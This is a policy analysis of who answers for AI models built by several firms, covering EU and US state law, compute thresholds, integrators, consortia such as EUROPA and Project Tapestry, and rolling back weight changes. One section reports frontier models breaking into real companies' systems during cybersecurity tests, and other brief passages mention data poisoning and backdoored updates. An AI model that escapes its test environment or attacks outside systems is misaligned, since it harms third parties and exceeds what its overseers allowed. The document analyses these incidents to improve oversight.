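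Moonshot would remain the provider of Kimi K2.5, and Cursor would have to document only what it added. Together, their documents should describe the whole model, but Moonshot may not have to produce its set. The Act exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk from the technical documentation requirement. Kimi K2.5's licence requires very large commercial users to display the model's name. The Commission allows licences to require attribution but rejects those that demand an additional licence above a certain number of users, so Moonshot has a reasonable case for the exemption. It would still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, the two most important documents for finding out whether the original text was licensed.

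Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's platform. Fireworks AI is unlikely to be the provider of Composer 2, because it supplied a service to Cursor, and Cursor sold the finished model under its own name.

### Developers under three US state laws

California, New York and Illinois also have laws on frontier models, but these focus on much larger models and companies than EU law does.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its computing threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or started to train, a model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply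 only to a "large frontier developer", whose annual revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner.

The definition of a frontier developer works well for a company that trains its own model. It fits shared work less well, because the threshold applies once to the model and again to the person. These invented cases show the difference, on a literal reading of the California text:

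| Case | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Three firms each train a module with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and merge them | Presumed systemic risk; usually the coordinator is the provider | Model too small |
| Three firms each put 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP into one model | Presumed systemic risk; usually the coordinator is the provider | Frontier model, but no firm has used 10²⁶ by itself |
| A firm adds 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to another firm's model of 1.2 × 10²⁶ | The modifier has used 42% of the original amount and becomes a provider | Frontier model, but the modifier has not used 10²⁶ by itself |

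A court might avoid the result in the second row by holding that a coordinator "uses" the computing its partners contribute. That reading would be natural if the coordinator paid for the computing or directed the work, but less so if the partners were equals. The law's treatment of affiliates does not solve the problem, because it adds up their revenue but has no similar provision for their computing, and independent firms in a consortium are not affiliates anyway.

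Once SpaceX controls Cursor, the revenue of the whole group, including affiliates, counts in deciding whether Cursor is a large developer. But Composer 2 seems to be well below 10²⁶ operations, so the change of ownership would not bring that model under SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act began with a different test. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own computing cost more than $5 million, including some that the EU's method of counting would leave out. The governor signed the Act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The 2026 amendments replaced the spending test with a revenue test like California's, which includes affiliates' revenue. The Act takes effect in January 2027. For a model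 built by several firms, it is likely to raise much the same question as SB 53 about whose computing a developer has "used".

Illinois' SB 315 goes further than either by requiring independent audits. This could help with a model built by several firms, because a developer that must be audited has a strong reason to require its suppliers, by contract, to give the auditor access. But the duty falls on the developer, and it does not by itself entitle the auditor to enter a supplier's data centre or read its data. Heron's supplier B could still refuse an auditor unless its contract with the integrator prevented it. If each firm in a consortium could argue that it was not the developer, it would also be unclear who had to hire the auditor.

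### Counting by model or by site

The EU and California count all the computing that went into a model, wherever it took place. A law can also count the computing capacity of each site. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, did both. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and owners to report large computing clusters. The order defined such a cluster as machines in a single data centre, connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second.

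The two thresholds in the order fitted together well for training at one site. A cluster with exactly the reportable capacity, running at 40% utilisation, would need

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds

or about 29 days, to train a model of reportable size. An official who knew where the large clusters were would therefore know where such a model could be trained within a month.

A site threshold is easier to check than a model threshold, and it applies before anyone has trained anything. The operator knows how many chips it has without asking its customers what they are doing, and an inspector can visit and count them. Under a model threshold, someone has to collect records from every site and supplier, and has to rely on the developer to identify them all.

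But a single data centre is no longer a good stand-in for a single training run. According to modelling, developers can escape per-site thresholds by splitting a run across sites. Under the order's definition of a cluster, Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta would have counted as two unrelated facilities, although Microsoft linked them so that they could work on the same job. The order's model threshold would still have applied to a run across both sites, but the cluster reports could not have been used to confirm the run's total computing.

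### Proposed remedies

One way to repair the site rule is to define a cluster by who controls it or what it is doing, rather than by building. Chips at several locations would count together if one company could use them for the same training run. This works for a company with its own data centres, but less well for rented chips, because each provider sees only its own part.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud companies should have to identify their largest AI customers and report on them, much as banks do with their customers. A regulator could then add up the computing that one customer rents from several providers. The customer might rent through subsidiaries, so the reports would have to identify who ultimately controls each account. Even then, the regulator would know only how much computing the customer used, not whether it all went into one model. The total would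 be most useful as a check on the developer's own declaration.

Successive modifications need a different solution. A regulator could count all modifications since the last version that had a provider, instead of counting each firm's separately. In the example with two modifiers, the second would then be responsible for 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of changes and would become a provider. This could be harsh on a small firm that added only the last 1%, so there should be a minimum below which a firm's own contribution does not count. The firm that crosses the threshold would also need to know what the others had done.

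The most helpful rule would require a short record of computing to accompany the weights. Each firm would state how much training it added, how much the model had already received and from whom, and whether any of the total was shared with another module. With a signed record linked to the hash of the weights, an integrator could add up the modules correctly, firms that modify a model could avoid the Commission's strict substitute figures, and an auditor would have a specific claim to test. The record would take almost no effort to produce, since the developer has to know how much computing it bought.

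For pooled training, California and New York could clarify that a developer "uses" any computing that others contribute to its model under an agreement. The EU could require a consortium to name its provider in writing before training begins. The members would then know who has to notify the Commission, and the named firm could insist on the records it needs while it still has leverage over the others.

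Changing the numbers would be easier than any of this but would not close the gaps. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review of the computing threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. If the threshold rose to 10²⁶, the three modules of 4 × 10²⁴ would fall below it even when added together, but three modules of 4 × 10²⁵ would raise the same problem.

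Under the Act, the Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, even if its training compute is below the threshold, and a panel of scientists can alert it to such a model. This could catch a powerful model distilled from a much larger one. But for a model produced by a chain of small modifications, the Commission would first have to decide which of the modifiers was its provider.

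## What changes when one firm integrates all the parts?

EU law is easiest to apply when a single firm integrates the model, because that firm is clearly the provider. An investigator knows where to start. But the integrator controls most of the evidence about its own work, and it may know little about what its suppliers did.

### The case for an integrator

Heron, the invented model, involves seven firms. If they all dealt with one another directly, there could be 21 separate relationships (7 × 6 / 2), each with its own terms on records and liability. If one firm acts as integrator, six contracts are enough. Anyone harmed by Heron would also know which company to approach, without first working out which dataset or site caused the problem.

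The integrator is usually the only firm that has the finished weights, so it can test the model as a whole. If the tests go badly, it can postpone the release without asking anyone's permission.

The integrating firm can also demand more from suppliers than an outside auditor could. A data supplier that would turn an auditor away may accept inspections to win a large contract. The integrator has the most leverage before it has chosen its suppliers, and the least where it has few suppliers to choose from, as with advanced chips.

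### The case against

An investigator who questions only the integrator sees only the logs and checkpoints that the integrator kept. If a developer and the operator of a rented data centre both record the same transfer, a false entry by one will conflict with the other's record. An integrator that buys its suppliers becomes simpler to question, but investigators lose this check, because a developer that owns the data centre keeps both records.

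The integrator may also be unable to answer. Cursor, for example, can't read Kimi K2.5's original training text unless Moonshot provides it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how individual firms in a supply chain keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably to protect commercial secrets. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk, and some risks appear only when technologies from different firms interact.

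An integrator might even prefer not to know. Suppose that checking a component costs c and that the component has a serious defect with probability p. If the integrator finds the defect, repairs and delay cost it R. If it doesn't check, the defect comes to light after release with probability q and costs it L. Checking saves money only if

c + pR < pqL

which is the same as

q > (R + c/p) / L

Suppose a check costs $1 million, the chance of a defect is 5%, repairs cost $30 million, and a defect exposed later would cost the integrator $200 million. Checking costs an average of $20 million per defect found, so finding and repairing one costs $50 million, or 25% of the later loss. An integrator would therefore save money by not checking if it thought the chance of a defect being exposed was below 25%. If it could pass half of the later loss on to the supplier, that threshold would rise to 50%.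 These amounts are invented, and companies also care about their reputations and about avoiding harm, but the calculation shows that being able to blame a supplier can weaken an integrator's checks long before anything goes wrong.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave this difficulty its name in 1980, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. He wanted to judge each official by what that person contributed, and by whether ignorance or compulsion was a good excuse. He rejected always blaming the person at the top, who may have known nothing about the decision, and blaming the whole group equally, because some members may have objected.

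Making an integrator answerable for everything may seem unfair, but the unfairness matters less for a company than for a leader blamed for subordinates' mistakes. A company can insure itself against a supplier's mistakes and include the cost in its prices, and the law can make it pay compensation without declaring it morally guilty.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), listing many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were the acceptance of bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and software companies' practice of claiming ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum wrote with Cooper, Laufer and others, revisits all four barriers and argues that machine learning creates new difficulties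 for accountability.

In 2023 Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh extended the analysis to "algorithmic supply chains", in which several firms jointly produce a service. Each firm can see only part of the chain, up to a limit they called its "accountability horizon". An integrator may see little beyond its direct suppliers. Outsiders often see even less, since *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have documented relatively little about which organisations supply which.

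David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus studied the same problem, also in 2023, by interviewing 27 AI engineers. Many did not think it was within their power, or part of their job, to answer the questions in responsible AI guidelines, and they left that work to people earlier or later in the chain. Widder and Nafus criticised guidelines that assume someone can see and control the entire system, and wanted people to take responsibility for the working relationships they actually have. This is a serious objection to relying on an integrator, because an engineer who assembles a model from other people's modules may have no better overview than anyone else.

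*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* also opposes making one firm responsible for a result that several produced, calling this "doctrinally incoherent". It would divide responsibility according to each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. That seems fair to the firms but hard on anyone harmed by the model, who would need evidence of what each firm did when the firms hold that evidence. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) warns that poor records along the chain can produce a "nobody's fault" environment, in which every participant can plausibly blame another.

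The integrator can answer to outsiders for the whole model and then recover money from its suppliers according to their share of the fault, so holding it responsible does not have to let the suppliers off.

*No One to Blame* (2026) finds that accountability can also break down within an organisation, when so many roles, teams and levels of management share responsibility that no single person is answerable. If an integrator buys a data supplier, the data is still handed over, but between departments instead of firms. The purchase does little to solve this problem unless the integrator also names someone responsible for checking that hand-over.

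### Four developers and one tester

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into outside companies' systems while Irregular, an Israeli security firm, was testing the models. All four developers had hired Irregular, so the incidents show how integrators behave when a failure begins with a supplier. Because the incidents happened during testing, they are not evidence about how anyone made the models.

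Irregular was running exercises in which a model had to break into a simulated network and find hidden information. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the firm invented a company name for one exercise without realising that the name matched a real domain, and that it left internet access on by mistake. In a small fraction of runs, models attacked the real company.

Anthropic controlled other parts of its tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring against misuse, and the company told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. The prompt was accurate only if Irregular had closed the connection, which neither company had confirmed. Less is public about how Meta and Google divided the work with Irregular.

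The four developers also differed in how they told the public:

| Developer | How it learned | When the public learned | How it explained the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Found the incidents in its own records on 23–24 July | 30 July, from Anthropic | A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August, from OpenAI | A misconfigured testing environment |
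| Meta | Irregular says it told the developers in late July | 5 August, after a press report | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | Irregular says it told the developers in late July | 18 September, after a press report | Internet access that Irregular left on by mistake |

The OpenAI entries come from a post by OpenAI (2026), and the date of Meta's confirmation comes from Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) reports Google's confirmation and Irregular's statement that all four cases were part of the same issue.

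Anthropic came closest to accepting fault. It said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is not an admission of liability. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", in a statement reproduced in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). Google said it had worked with its partner on changes to the partner's testing processes, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that in November Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation before a model's deployment, so the developers' release schedules may have contributed to that pressure.

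Anthropic's response supports the case for an integrator. The company had records of its own tests, reviewed 141,006 runs, stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious runs, and then told Irregular. But it started looking only after OpenAI had disclosed a different break-in, at Hugging Face, and its own earliest incidents dated from April. Only six of the reviewed runs involved a breach, so someone who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one.

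Continuous monitoring can work much faster. OpenAI's post also describes a separate evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the models internet access. The institute started the evaluation on 25 July, noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and contained the activity within about an hour.

Google's response supports the case against having one firm integrate all the parts. Its model entered three companies' systems in May. Google made sure that the companies knew, but decided that a public announcement was unnecessary because the intrusions had caused no harm, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Google may have been right about the harm, but it was judging its own model, and the public could not examine that judgement until journalists found out about the incidents.

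Only Irregular was in a position to know that all four developers were affected. The Record reported that in August the company declined to say whether there were incidents beyond the three already announced, though Irregular later said it had told Google in July. Irregular's post says the company waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but the post appeared before Google had commented. Confidentiality terms may explain Irregular's silence. If so, contracts that let each developer control disclosure kept outsiders from learning that four apparent failures had one source.

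Some facts are still unclear. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites an unnamed source who said that Meta's model had changed the other company's internal systems. ComplexDiscovery noted in August that Meta had neither confirmed this nor released a full incident report. US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta to provide a timeline, complete transcripts and the name of whoever could approve a test with reduced safeguards by 7 September. Meta does not appear to have replied publicly, and a letter from one senator cannot compel it to.

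### The breach at Mercor

A breach in spring 2026 involved Mercor, a supplier much closer to training. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It confirmed that the breach may have exposed sensitive company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The attackers had tampered with LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects software to AI models, so the weak point was one of Mercor's own suppliers, which the AI developers had not chosen.

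Meta paused its work with Mercor after a data breach linked to LiteLLM, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), which cites WIRED. Benzinga reports that OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the attackers had obtained its proprietary datasets, and that OpenAI said the breach did not affect its users' data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic also investigated and that a class action lawsuit affects more than 40,000 people.

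Meta's pause shows that a large customer can act against a supplier without waiting for a regulator or a court. But stopping new work does nothing about information that has already leaked. A developer would probably have to rely on Mercor's records to find out what the attackers took.

These reports describe exposed information and contain no claim that anyone altered the training data. An attacker who could change a supplier's files would be a greater danger to the finished model, since a few hundred documents may be enough to plant hidden behaviour. The breach also shows a risk of giving more people access to suppliers' records. Mercor worked for several rivals, so one intrusion put all their secrets at risk, and an auditor who collected copies from many suppliers would be an equally attractive target. Inspecting such records at the supplier's premises would be safer.

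### Boeing's 787 batteries

Aviation has much more experience with integrators and their suppliers. On 7 January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later the same type of battery failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, which made an emergency landing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the country's 787s.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents, examined the Boston fire. Boeing had hired the French firm Thales to design part of the aircraft's electrical system, and Thales had subcontracted the batteries to GS Yuasa of Japan. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing remained responsible for integrating and certifying the equipment. Boeing had to show the Federal Aviation Administration that the battery installation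 met nine special requirements.

As part of that work, Boeing estimated that a battery cell would vent, or release gas and fluid, about once in 10 million flight hours. The whole fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when the two incidents occurred. At Boeing's rate, the expected number of incidents was

52,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0052

and the chance of two or more was about 0.0052² / 2, or 1 in 74,000. The estimate was almost certainly wrong.

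Boeing also believed that one overheating cell would not set off the other seven. According to a separate NTSB safety letter, this conclusion rested partly on a test that GS Yuasa ran in 2006 during development, not for certification. GS Yuasa drove a nail into one cell, and only that cell vented. But the test battery differed from the final design, and GS Yuasa did not run the test at the battery's maximum operating temperature of 70°C. When the testing firm UL drove a nail into one cell at 70°C during the investigation, the failure spread to every cell.

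GS Yuasa's result was valid only for the battery and conditions tested. Boeing relied on it for a different battery under harsher conditions. An integrator makes the same mistake if it relies on a supplier's safety tests after further training has changed the model's weights.

Boeing also could not tell exactly how hot the cells were once the aircraft was flying, because the battery measured temperature at only two points, on metal bars that connected the cells. In UL's tests the cells were hotter than these bars, and the readings lagged behind. But Boeing could have learned more about the manufacturing. When investigators visited GS Yuasa's factory, they found that welding could leave debris in the cells and that the final inspection could not reliably detect it. The FAA's oversight of Boeing, Boeing's of Thales and Thales' of GS Yuasa had all failed to ensure that manufacturing followed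 established industry practice.

Boeing changed the battery and put it in a steel enclosure, with a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. In April 2013 the FAA required US 787s to have the modified installation before flying again. The NTSB also wanted Boeing to supervise its suppliers more closely, including secondary ones such as GS Yuasa, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe blames Boeing and FAA for 787 Dreamliner battery fire* (2014). But 15 of its 18 recommendations went to the FAA, two to Boeing and one to GS Yuasa, according to AVweb's *NTSB Recommends Changes In Battery Certification*. Having one clearly responsible integrator had not made up for weak outside oversight.

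The comparison with AI has limits. Boeing could redesign the battery and enclose it in steel, but a developer cannot isolate one supplier's data after training has spread its effects through all the weights. Investigators could scan the burned cells and test others of the same type, but they can rarely tell from finished weights which document caused a particular behaviour. Aircraft also need certification before they carry passengers, and the FAA could ground them when they failed. Frontier AI has no equivalent certification, and nobody can recall open weights that others have downloaded. These differences make it even more important for AI developers to collect evidence before and during training.

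### When an integrator improves accountability

It is easier to hold someone responsible when one firm integrates all the parts, provided that firm cannot control what everyone else finds out. Preventing such control requires changes to both the firm's contracts and the law.

Audit rights have to reach the integrator's suppliers and their subcontractors. Boeing depended on Thales to supervise GS Yuasa, and Mercor's customers were exposed through LiteLLM, a free software library that Mercor used. An integrator can require every supplier to grant access for audits and to put the same term in its contracts with subcontractors. The independent auditor should be able to use this right directly, because an integrator that preferred not to know about problems would leave it unused. Free software may come with no contract to put the term in, so the supplier has to check the software itself and record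 each version it installs.

The integrator should not be able to alter the records afterwards. During training it can deposit hashes of its data lists, logs and checkpoints with an outside organisation, while site operators and suppliers keep their own copies. Those copies would help even if the integrator deleted something or left it out from the start. If the integrator owns a site, someone outside the company has to act as witness in place of the operator.

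Suppliers also need duties that continue after delivery. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary prompted by this summer's incidents, proposes terms for testing that would also suit training. A tester would keep a dated record of the configuration used in every run and warn all customers whose runs had used a faulty one, even if it discovered the fault while working for someone else. Customers could also have their past runs checked. Under similar terms, a data supplier that found corrupted documents would have to warn every developer that had bought them, including those whose models were already on the market.

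These duties should last as long as anyone uses a model that contains the supplier's work. A small supplier may not survive that long, so the integrator could require it to carry insurance and leave its records with a third party. The contract should let the integrator recover losses from the supplier only if the integrator carried out the agreed checks. Otherwise the integrator would have less reason to look for defects, because it could expect compensation for them.

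Finally, outsiders need access that does not depend on the integrator's consent. Such access raises q, the chance in the earlier calculation that a hidden defect will come to light, which gives the integrator more reason to find the defect first. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work by agreement, so the companies still decide how much the evaluators see. A court can order a company to produce internal documents. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general says the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. No court has yet tested that claim, and a lawsuit is a slow way to learn about a defect in a model already in use.

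A permanent accident investigator would be quicker. The National Transportation Safety Board does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages, so companies have less reason to hide their mistakes from it. An AI investigator with similar protections would need the power to question suppliers as well as developers. Irregular has an office in the United States, so a US investigator could have questioned it directly in late July and learned, about seven weeks before the public did, that Google was affected.

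## Who answers for a model built by a consortium?

In a consortium, each member can keep its own records of the work, so no single company controls all the evidence. But an investigator may have to question every member to find out who made a particular decision.

Two projects begun in 2026 share control in very different ways. One company leads EUROPA, a European model. Project Tapestry is a plan for organisations around the world to improve a shared model without sharing their data. Both projects expect their first models in 2027.

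### EUROPA

In February 2026 the European Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a contest to find a team that could build a general-purpose model with at least 400 billion parameters. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) lists the conditions. A private company based in the EU and under EU control had to lead the team, though academic partners could join. Applicants needed experience with models of more than 100 billion parameters. The winner has to comply with the AI Act and publish the model's weights and architecture.

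On 19 June the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn, which sells AI to banks, governments and heavy industry. According to the Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the model will be open-source and cover all 24 official EU languages. 葉 (2026), summarising foreign press reports in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*, lists the other members as IAIS and IIS, two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, and puts the model's planned size at about 500 billion parameters. The project has not announced which member will collect the data, run the training or test the result.

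heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* reports that the developers plan a mixture of experts, and that Domyn has already built models with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters. But Domyn intends to train the new one from scratch, according to CNA's *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*. If it does, nobody will have to ask another developer what the starting weights had learned, as they would with Cursor's Composer 2.

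The consortium's prize will be up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year, on one or more machines (EuroHPC JU, 2026). EuroHPC is a body through which the EU and participating countries pool their supercomputers. Domyn (2026) calls the prize one of the largest allocations of AI computing that the EU has ever granted.

It is still modest by frontier standards. EuroHPC's largest working machine, JUPITER in Germany, has 24,000 GPUs, according to Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. A 2.5% share of JUPITER is 600 GPUs. If each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and runs at 40% utilisation, a year's work comes to

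600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The other machines add to this, so the full grant may exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. But for the grant to match the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, EuroHPC's total capacity would have to be about five times JUPITER's. The contest's goal was a model that outperforms the state of the art, which seems out of reach on the grant alone.

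Domyn may have more computing power of its own. In August it raised about $1.1 billion, roughly 90% of it debt, to expand its Colosseum supercomputer in southern Italy, according to *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt* (Stanciuc, 2026). It is unclear how much of Colosseum, if any, will be used for EUROPA.

Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, has promised more openness than the contest requires. CNA reports that he described the future model as fully open source and reproducible. To reproduce it, outsiders would need the training data as well as the weights. But Domyn plans to collect data from governments and other institutions, and some of them may not allow publication. Outsiders could then run the model but not repeat its training or check everything that went into it.

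In June Sharka said the model would be ready within a year, and the reports that 葉 summarised at the end of October still gave 2027 as the expected date. On 20 October Domyn released Domyn Edge, a much smaller model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 13 trillion tokens using the Leonardo supercomputer. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. This is evidence that Domyn can finish a long training run on a European public machine, but it is little guide to how the consortium will work together. aicentral points out in *Sovereign Compute* that the EU has no second team to turn to if the consortium fails.

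### Project Tapestry

The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* describes a meeting in Paris on 7–8 May 2026, where about 30 researchers and representatives of companies and public institutions planned a different kind of consortium. The AI Alliance is an international network that promotes open AI, and IBM staff have a prominent part in the project. The plan works in cycles:

1. The consortium chooses or trains a shared base model.
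2. Each partner receives a copy and trains it further on its own data.
3. The partner sends back the change in the weights and keeps the data.
4. Reviewers examine the change, and the project merges it into the base if they accept it.
5. The new base goes out to all the partners, and the cycle starts again.

This resembles DiLoCo, with a review added before each merger. Partners can also keep their own versions, adapted to their languages, laws or industries.

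A principle the organisers call "anti-capture" shaped the design. Christopher Nguyễn, whose company Aitomatic helped organise the workshop, wants to protect partners "through the architecture and not just policy" from losing access because someone else changes strategy. A partner that has the weights on its own machines can keep using them whatever the others decide.

Partners would choose among several ways of contributing data. They could publish it, let the consortium train on it but not share it, or keep it on their own computers and return only weight changes. They could also use it only for their own version of the model, and the consortium would then never see anything derived from it.

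Dean Wampler of IBM wants to base the review on open-source software practice, where trusted maintainers decide which changes to accept and a public history records each one. The comparison fails at the most important point, because a maintainer can read a proposed change to a program, but a change to a model with 100 billion weights is a list of 100 billion numbers, and nobody can tell by reading it what it will do. The reviewers would have to test the changed model instead, and an update can pass such a test while hiding a harmful behaviour, as Covenant-72B's automatic filter shows. If the partner's data never leave its computers, the reviewers can't inspect them for an explanation either.

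The AI Alliance set out several first steps in May: choosing a starting model and a team, cataloguing data, demonstrating that a model can be adapted to another culture, and exchanging weight changes between at least two partners. The workshop report describes plans, so it doesn't show whether any of these demonstrations has since succeeded. Google's work on DiLoCo has already shown that sites can train separately and merge their changes. An exchange between two friendly partners would therefore add little unless it also tested the review of updates, preferably by having one partner try to get a bad update approved.

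### Who can decide what

The table compares the two projects. "Not found" means that the announcements or the workshop report do not contain the answer, though a private agreement or the contest's guide for applicants might.

| | EUROPA | Tapestry, as planned in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the final weights? | Before release: not found. After release: anyone with a copy | The consortium manages the base; each partner controls its own version |
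| Who can inspect a partner's data? | Not found | Anyone, the consortium or only the partner, depending on how it contributes |
| Who can refuse a contribution? | Not found | Reviewers, whom the project had yet to name |
| Who can halt release? | Not found | Not found |
| Who answers to a regulator? | Probably Domyn | Unsettled; perhaps the non-profit body that hosts the project |

The entry for Domyn follows from the Commission's guidelines, which usually treat a consortium's coordinator as the provider. Domyn would then have to answer for data that a Fraunhofer institute selected. So before training starts, Domyn needs a written right to see and reject that data.

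EuroHPC also has some power because it controls the machines. It could presumably interrupt training by withdrawing access, but it could not stop the members from publishing weights they had already copied.

Tapestry had no settled legal body to sign anything because its governance was still being drafted. A harder problem is that a provider must publish a summary of the training content, but under Tapestry's most private option for contributing to the base, the provider would never see that content. It would have to copy each partner's description and trust that it was accurate. The partners could reduce this risk by letting an auditor inspect the data confidentially on their premises before training.

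### Rolling back a contribution

If reviewers accept a change and later learn that the partner had trained on corrupted documents, Wampler's design would let them roll back that one change. Simply subtracting it from the current weights gives the wrong result if anyone has since trained the merged model further.

A model with a single weight is enough to show why. The weight starts at 0, and the project adds up the changes it receives. Partner A takes part only in the first round and adds 4. Partner B's data fit best when the weight is 4, and in each round B moves the weight halfway from its current value to 4.

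| | With A | If A had never taken part |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0 | 0 |
| A's change in round 1 | +4 | none |
| B's change in round 1 | +2 | +2 |
| Weight after round 1 | 6 | 2 |
| B's change in round 2 | −1 | +1 |
| Weight after round 2 | 5 | 3 |

Subtracting A's change after the second round gives 5 − 4 = 1, but without A the weight would have been 3. The results differ because the subtraction leaves B's reaction to A in place. B lowered the weight in round 2 only because A had pushed it too high.

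For a single small training step in a larger model, the part that remains after the subtraction is roughly

leftover ≈ −η H Δ_A

where Δ_A is A's change, η is the size of B's training step, and H describes how B's gradient responds when the weights move. In the example η is 0.5, H is 1 and Δ_A is 4, so the leftover is −2, exactly the difference between 1 and 3. In a real model H is an enormous table that links the weights to one another. A's change to one weight can therefore alter B's later changes to many others, and subtracting A's list of numbers puts none of those right.

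In this example, the error grows with delay. After many more rounds, B will have brought the weight close to 4 whether or not A took part, so subtracting A's change at that point would leave a weight near 0. A real model may also have the opposite problem, because hidden behaviour can survive a lot of later training.

Rollback does work if it happens soon enough. Straight after round 1, subtracting A's change gives 6 − 4 = 2, which is correct. Tapestry should therefore test every merged base before sending it out. (If the project uses momentum, as DiLoCo does, it also has to remove A's share of the movement carried over to the next round.)

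After that, the only general remedy is to retrain. The project would return to the last checkpoint before A's change, merge that round again without A, and repeat every later round. The other partners' changes from A's round are still usable because they started from the same clean weights, but their later changes are not. If A contributed in round 10 of 100, the partners would have to repeat 90 rounds, and each would need to have kept its data. If a partner had left, the consortium could not make it take part, so the result would differ from a model trained without A from the start.

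Good records make retraining possible, but developers still have to do it. At the workshop, Hector Liu, who works on the K2 models at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, argued that developers must be able to trace checkpoints back to their training data in case a government wants a particular collection removed. With such a record, Tapestry could work out which rounds it would need to repeat.

With separable modules, like the experts in FlexOlmo, the project could delete one partner's block of weights without changing the rest. This would avoid most of the retraining, but the model would perform somewhat worse. A sensible compromise would be to train the shared base only on inspectable data and keep each partner's private data in its own module, trained separately throughout.

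Neither method affects copies that the partners already have. If a national laboratory has built its own version on a corrupted base, the consortium can send it a corrected base but can't force it to start again. The anti-capture principle prevents that kind of control to protect partners from a coordinator that turns hostile, but it also stops a responsible coordinator from recalling a dangerous model.

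### "Airbus for AI"

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, August 2025) proposes a larger consortium for countries that cannot afford a frontier model alone. Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the UK and other "middle powers" would set up a Public AI Company modelled on Airbus, which European governments created to compete with American aircraft makers. At Airbus, France worked on avionics and final assembly, Germany on fuselages, the UK on wings and Spain on tail sections.

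Each country would choose a national entity, which might be a public laboratory or a private company such as Mistral. Together these entities would pre-train models, share computing and sell access under one brand. Each would adapt the shared models to local languages and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines operate aircraft that Airbus builds.

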